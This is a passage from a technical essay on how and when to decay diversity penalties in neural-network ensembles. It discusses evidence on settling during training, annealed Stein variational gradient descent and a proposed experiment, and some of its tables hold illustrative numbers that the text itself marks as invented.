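6. Choose the smallest weight whose worst-shift accuracy is within one standard error of the best, provided that ordinary performance stays acceptable. This rule is an inference, meant to avoid paying for differences that may be noise.
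7. Check the chosen ensemble for offsetting shifts by dropping members at random. Experiments on learner collusion support this check.
8. Compare it once with the independent ensembles on the reserved shift. If it does not win there, use ordinary training. Reserving the data guards against a lucky choice, but success on one new shift does not guarantee success on another.
9. If labelled examples arrive after deployment, use some to reweight the members and keep others to check the result. HyRe's experiments support the reweighting, and the separate check follows from ordinary statistics.

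Invented results for steps 5 and 6 show why a single column is not enough. The losses are on ordinary validation data.

| Penalty weight | Member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss | Worst-shift accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 60% |

The best penalty weight is 0 by member loss, 0.3 by ensemble loss, 0.6 by worst-shift accuracy and 0.9 by the Jensen gap. With a standard error of 2 points, the rule in step 6 selects 0.6. If an independent ensemble with the same compute reached 62 per cent accuracy on the reserved shift and the penalised one reached 59, the engineer should still choose the independent ensemble.

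## When should the pressure to differ decay?

An engineer can weaken a diversity penalty as training goes on, use a weaker one for larger models, reduce it for members trained later in a sequence, or remove it for examples that the members already get right. All four can be called "decay", but different evidence bears on each, so a result that supports one is weak support for the others.

### Larger models, later members and easier examples

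Weaker pressure on larger models has the most support. Abe and colleagues found that penalties that usually helped small networks usually hurt large ones, and in one of Webb and colleagues' experiments the best weight fell steadily as member size increased. Both groups kept the weight fixed within each training run, so their results don't support lowering it during training.

The limited evidence on later members of a sequence is against relaxing the pressure. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis's projected gradient descent blocks three more directions per layer after every round. The tenth network has to avoid 27 directions and the hundredth 297, and training becomes impossible once the blocked directions fill a layer. On the stacked images of digits and vehicles, networks started using the vehicle only after many rounds, so relaxing the constraint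 for later members would probably have led them to use the digit again.

Yunis's CKA penalty compares each new network with only one earlier network at a time, so the pressure to differ stays about the same as the sequence grows. It produced better features on photographs than projected gradient descent. But the two methods differ in many other ways, and Yunis did not compare growing and steady pressure within either method.

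The idea of lifting the pressure from easy examples answers a complaint that Yunis makes about negative correlation learning, which rewards members for disagreeing even when they are right. His alternative changes the training loss instead of adding a penalty. If an earlier language model gave the correct token a probability $p$, the new model's loss on that token gets a weight proportional to

$$1+\gamma(1-p).$$

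With $\gamma$ at 1, a token that the earlier model predicted with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 1.05, and one that it predicted with 0.10 gets 1.90. Every token keeps some weight, because training on mistakes alone could teach the new model new spurious features. This weighting gave no significant gain over new seeds. Yunis suspects that the hard tokens largely define the same task as the whole dataset, in which case giving them more weight produces much the same model.

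Rubinstein and colleagues concentrated a disagreement loss on hard images, and their formula shows that shifting pressure away from easy images can conflict with reducing it overall. The average disagreement weight in a batch is one divided by the ensemble's average loss. As that loss falls from 2 to 0.5, the pressure shifts away from easy images, but the average weight rises from 0.5 to 2.

### A constant weight is not constant pressure

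One reason to reduce the pressure to differ during training is that a penalty with a fixed weight can grow stronger relative to the training signal from the label. In the earlier two-feature example, that signal fell from 0.5 to 0.007 as the network became confident. A penalty that exerts a constant force of 0.01 on the raw score would start out 2 per cent as strong as the signal and end up about one and a half times as strong. To keep the original ratio, the engineer would have to cut the penalty weight about 75-fold.

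The balance shifts towards the penalty just as predictions become confident and correct, which is when pushing outputs apart does the most harm.

In negative correlation learning, by contrast, the pressure to differ shrinks as the members converge. For squared error and outputs that can move freely, each member's deviation from the average shrinks at the rate $1-\lambda$, as before. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ varies, the deviation after training time $T$ is $e^{-T(1-\bar\lambda)}$ times its initial value, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average weight over the run. A weight that falls linearly from 0.8 to 0 therefore leaves as much disagreement as one that rises linearly from 0 to 0.8 or one that stays at 0.4. The error of the ensemble's average is also the same in all three cases.

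So in the simplest model, the timing of the pressure makes no difference. If early pressure is better in real networks, the reason must be something this model leaves out. A likely reason is that networks build features early and then keep them.

### How much do members settle early?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this for their byte-level language models. They branched copies from a parent at four points in training and compared the final spread between parent and copy with the spread between two models trained separately from the start. The table shows the share of spread lost, averaged over five model sizes, and the share given by their fitted formula, $0.846\,(b/T)^{0.467}$, where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the two models shared.

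| Training shared | Spread lost, measured | Spread lost, formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 12.5% | 32% | 32% |
| 62.5% | 69% | 68% |

According to the formula, sharing the first 1 per cent of training reduces the spread by 10 per cent, sharing the first 10 per cent reduces it by 29 per cent, and sharing the first half reduces it by 61 per cent. Early training therefore has a disproportionately large effect, but two models that separate after the first tenth still develop about 71 per cent of the full spread.

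The evidence behind the formula is thin. The five model sizes range from about 3 to 170 million parameters, with one parent and one independent partner at each, so the 20 fitted points are far from independent. At a sixth, smaller size, the earliest branch had 4 per cent more spread than the independent pair, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to leave it out of the fit. The formula also fails at the end of training, where it gives a loss of 85 per cent for two identical models. A separate fit on recent web text gave similar losses of 11, 31 and 63 per cent for the same three fractions, but it used the same trained models.

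Model size may also matter. Branching after 62.5 per cent of training reduced the spread by 75 per cent in the smallest of the five models and by 62 per cent in the largest. If that trend is real, larger models settle somewhat later, and the formula would overstate the loss of spread for models of the size companies deploy.

The experiment also measures what sharing removes, not what a penalty could add. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested only one reward for diversity, which they applied at a constant weight over the last 37.5 per cent of training. At a weight of 1, the members got worse, which cancelled nearly all the gain from the added spread. This result fits the view that pressure should come early, but the same reward might have done no better at the start of training.

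Yunis adds evidence from inside the networks. He followed the singular vectors of each weight matrix through training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. For a direction with singular vectors $u_j$ and $v_j$, he measured its agreement with its final state by

$$\big|\langle u_j(t)v_j(t)^{\top},\,u_j(T)v_j(T)^{\top}\rangle\big| ,$$

which is 1 when the direction has stopped changing. The leading directions settled before the trailing ones. They also matter more, since removing the lower half of the directions from nearly every layer left performance close to that of the full network.

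The leading directions settle earlier than the others, but Yunis gives no point in training by which they have settled, and in the image classifier the agreement jumped midway, probably because the learning rate dropped tenfold. In an experiment more useful for the question of timing, he disturbed the weights at random before the leading directions had settled. Two branches of the same network normally ended up sharing those directions, but with large enough disturbances they did not. A push at that stage can therefore change where a network ends up. This does not show that the new directions carry different features, because a network that relies on the grass can do so through many different weights.

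When an engineer fine-tunes a pretrained model, most of the early period has already passed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also branched their models by training only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen parent. These pairs had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that retrained all their weights from the same point. The adapters also used a different optimiser set-up, so freezing the parent may not explain the whole drop.

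### What happens when the pressure stops

Once the penalty is removed, ensemble members may drift back to the feature they were kept from. The two-feature network shows when this is likely. Suppose the background signal is three times as strong as the shape signal, and a penalty has made one member rely only on shape. When the engineer removes the penalty, ordinary training raises the background weight three times as fast as the shape weight, and the member eventually starts classifying the cow on the beach as a camel. The table gives the time this takes, as a multiple of the time an unpenalised network needs to reach a probability of 0.993 from scratch.

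| Member's probability for the right answer at release | Time until it misclassifies the beach cow |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 5.5 |
| 0.993 | 503 |

If the penalty stops while the member is still unsure, its effect disappears almost at once. If it stops when the member is confident, the labels give so little signal that the member hardly changes, and in practice training ends long before it goes back to relying on the background. For a penalty on gradients, this suggests waiting until the members fit the training data. A penalty on outputs has a narrower window, because by the time it is safe to stop, the penalty has begun to damage confident predictions.

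Weight decay removes this protection. It keeps shrinking both weights while training on the labels rebuilds them, mostly through the stronger signal, and the background weight settles at three times the shape weight. The network then classifies the cow on the beach as a camel. The earlier regularisation example for negative correlation learning behaves the same way. With a penalty weight of 0.9, the members keep half of the deviation among their targets. After the penalty stops, that share falls to 0.14 in the time ordinary training takes to reduce an error to about a seventh of its initial size, and it ends at 0.09, the same value as without a penalty. Most large networks train with some weight decay, so there is a serious possibility that a member will drift back once the pressure to differ ends.

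The other objection is that pressure at the start acts on noise. Before the members have learned anything, their outputs differ only because of their random starting weights, and a penalty on outputs can only enlarge those differences. A gradient penalty has little effect until both networks begin to use the same cue, because the gradients of two untrained networks with many inputs are already nearly at right angles to each other.

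Yunis's work on pruning offers a parallel. Pruning deletes most of a network's weights and trains the rest. If the weights to keep are chosen at the end of training, the pruned network can restart from an early point and do well. Choosing them too early makes the network train poorly, which Yunis attributes to losing directions that have not yet formed but will matter later. An early diversity penalty could do similar harm, but the harm should be smaller because the penalty changes the path of training without deleting any weights.

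Some methods that worked raise the pressure during training instead of lowering it. ACE increases its limit on disagreement from zero to the full value, which makes sense if the heads first have to learn something worth disagreeing about. Mehrtens and colleagues tried applying their noise-image penalty for only the first three epochs, and this did not help. Three epochs is very short, and if the members were still unsure when the penalty stopped, we would expect that failure from the two-feature example.

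An engineer can check for both problems by recording which cue each member uses at release and again at the end of training. If the members differ at release but agree at the end, they have returned to the same cue. If they don't differ at release either, the pressure never produced separate features, and starting the decay later may work better.

### Schedules

Here $s=t/T$ is the fraction of training completed and $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight. The table shows five schedules and a constant weight, using $\lambda_0=0.8$. The cyclical schedule has $C=2$ cycles. The loss-triggered schedule uses the members' mean loss $L$, which falls from $L_0=1.2$ to 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.12 in this invented run.

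| Schedule | Weight | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\lambda_0$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear | $\lambda_0(1-s)$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Linear over the first 60% | $\lambda_0\max(0,1-s/0.6)$ | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cosine | $\tfrac12\lambda_0(1+\cos\pi s)$ | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.40 |
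| Cyclical | $\lambda_0\big(1-(Cs \bmod 1)\big)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Loss-triggered | $\lambda_0\min(1,L/L_0)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The last column matters for any comparison. A linear schedule may beat a constant weight of 0.8 only because it applies half as much pressure, so it should be compared with a constant weight of 0.4.

The loss-triggered rule adapts to the model, since a large network that learns quickly would lose its penalty sooner. But if the penalty damages the members, their loss stays high, which keeps the penalty high. A safer rule would compare the members with an ordinary network at the same step and halve $\lambda$ whenever their mean loss is worse by more than a set amount. This would limit the damage to the members without setting how much they should disagree, as a diversity target would.

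### Where fading pressure has a record

The most developed version comes from statistics. Stein variational gradient descent is a method for representing a probability distribution by a set of points, called particles. Each particle moves towards regions of high probability and away from the other particles. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, multiply the pull towards high probability by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that rises from 0 to 1. For a target density $p$ and a kernel $k$ that measures how close two particles are, particle $i$ moves in the direction

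$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\gamma(t)\,k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla\log p(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big].$$

The right-hand term is the repulsion. It never fades in absolute terms, but its strength relative to the pull is $1/\gamma(t)$, which starts very high and falls to 1. An ensemble trained this way would keep a diversity penalty until the end of training.

Annealing addresses a problem much like simplicity bias. On a distribution with five separate peaks, ordinary particles all gathered at the peak nearest their starting point, while annealed particles covered all five. On a grid of 16 peaks, ordinary particles reached only the nearest four, while annealed particles reached all 16. Changing the range of the repulsion did not help the ordinary particles.

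D'Angelo and Fortuin also compared schedules. A linear rise, $\gamma=t/T$, was not the best, because it spends too long between exploring and settling. They preferred a sharper change,

$$\gamma(t)=\tanh\!\big[(1.3\,t/T)^p\big].$$

With $p=5$, repulsion a quarter of the way through is still about 276 times as strong as under the standard balance, compared with 4 times for the linear schedule. Three quarters of the way through, both ratios are below 1.5. The sharper $p=5$ schedule can send particles to peaks very far from where they started. A cyclical schedule that alternates between exploring and settling generally did best.

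*Stein Variational Gradient Descent Without Gradient* (2018) had already described a version of this idea that starts with a large repulsive force and gradually lowers it. *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Full-Waveform Inversion* (2024) applied the sharp and cyclical schedules to the practical problem of inferring underground structure from seismic waves.

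Little of this carries over directly to ensembles of classifiers. D'Angelo and Fortuin tested only artificial mixtures of peaks, in at most 100 dimensions, and no neural networks. Their particles need to spread out to represent the whole distribution, whereas an ensemble gains from disagreement only where it corrects a mistake. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. But the mechanism does carry over. When many solutions exist and all the members are drawn to the nearest one, strong repulsion at the start can spread them out, and they can stay spread out as it weakens.

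A recent example uses a neural network but has no ensemble. Frahm, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *KINESYS*, adapt an image editor to a single request, such as adding smoke to a photograph in the style of a reference picture. Each run fine-tunes one set of LoRA weights on three candidate images made from different random noise. A penalty on similarity keeps the candidates from converging, with a weight of

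$$\lambda(t)=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{t}{0.6\,T}\Big),\qquad T=100 .$$

The penalty's weight falls to 0.5 at step 30 and zero at step 60, so that later steps can be devoted to making the edit correct. The reasoning is the same as for ensembles, but Frahm and colleagues did not compare the fading weight with a constant one or with no penalty. They also choose the final version from checkpoints saved from the 16th update onwards, when the weight is still about 0.73, so the version they keep may never have trained without the penalty. The three candidates also come from one model and vary in how the smoke looks, which has no bearing on whether separate models make the same mistakes.

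Adaptive negative correlation learning would set $\lambda$ from measurements during training, such as the members' errors, instead of following a timetable. No known study tests it on shifted data. The simple model above suggests that it would have limited benefit for regression, where an adaptive rule could only change the average weight. Any such rule should keep $\lambda$ below 1.

### An experiment that would decide it

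I know of no direct comparison of constant and decaying penalties on a distribution-shift benchmark either, although one may exist. Mehrtens and colleagues ran the closest test, but they stopped the penalty after three epochs and did not match the total pressure.

A decisive experiment would hold the average weight fixed and vary only its timing.

| Group | Weight during training | Average |
|---|---|---|
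| Independent seeds | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Falling | 0.8 to 0 | 0.4 |
| Rising | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Delayed | 0 for the first 5%, then 0.84 to 0 | 0.4 |

The rising group is essential for testing whether early pressure matters. If falling and rising weights both beat a constant one, varying the weight may help, but early pressure has no special value. The delayed group tests whether pressure before features form does harm. The independent seeds should get the same computing budget as the penalised ensembles, and the comparison should be repeated at several average weights, since 0.4 may be too high for a large network at any point in training.

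The stacked digits and vehicles would make a good first dataset, because swapping one half of the image shows which cue a member uses. Repeating the swap at several points in training would show whether members return to the digit. Waterbirds or Camelyon17 should follow, because an effect that appears only in constructed images would have little practical use. The experiment needs at least two network sizes, each with and without weight decay. It also needs both a gradient penalty and an output penalty, since the arguments about timing differ between them.

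The main result would be the accuracy of the averaged prediction on a shift not used in tuning, reported alongside the members' mean loss and the Jensen gap. If that accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across ensembles, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power takes about 16 ensembles per group. The five groups in the table would therefore need 80 ensembles for each combination of network and penalty, which is feasible with small networks but takes a lot of compute with large ones.

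Reducing the pressure during training would be justified if the group with falling pressure beat the groups with constant and rising pressure at the same average weight, and its members still used different cues at the end. If its members differed halfway through but then converged on the digit, the engineer would need to keep some pressure on until training stops, or stop training sooner. If all the penalised groups performed equally well, the timing would not be worth tuning, and the engineer would only need to choose the average weight.
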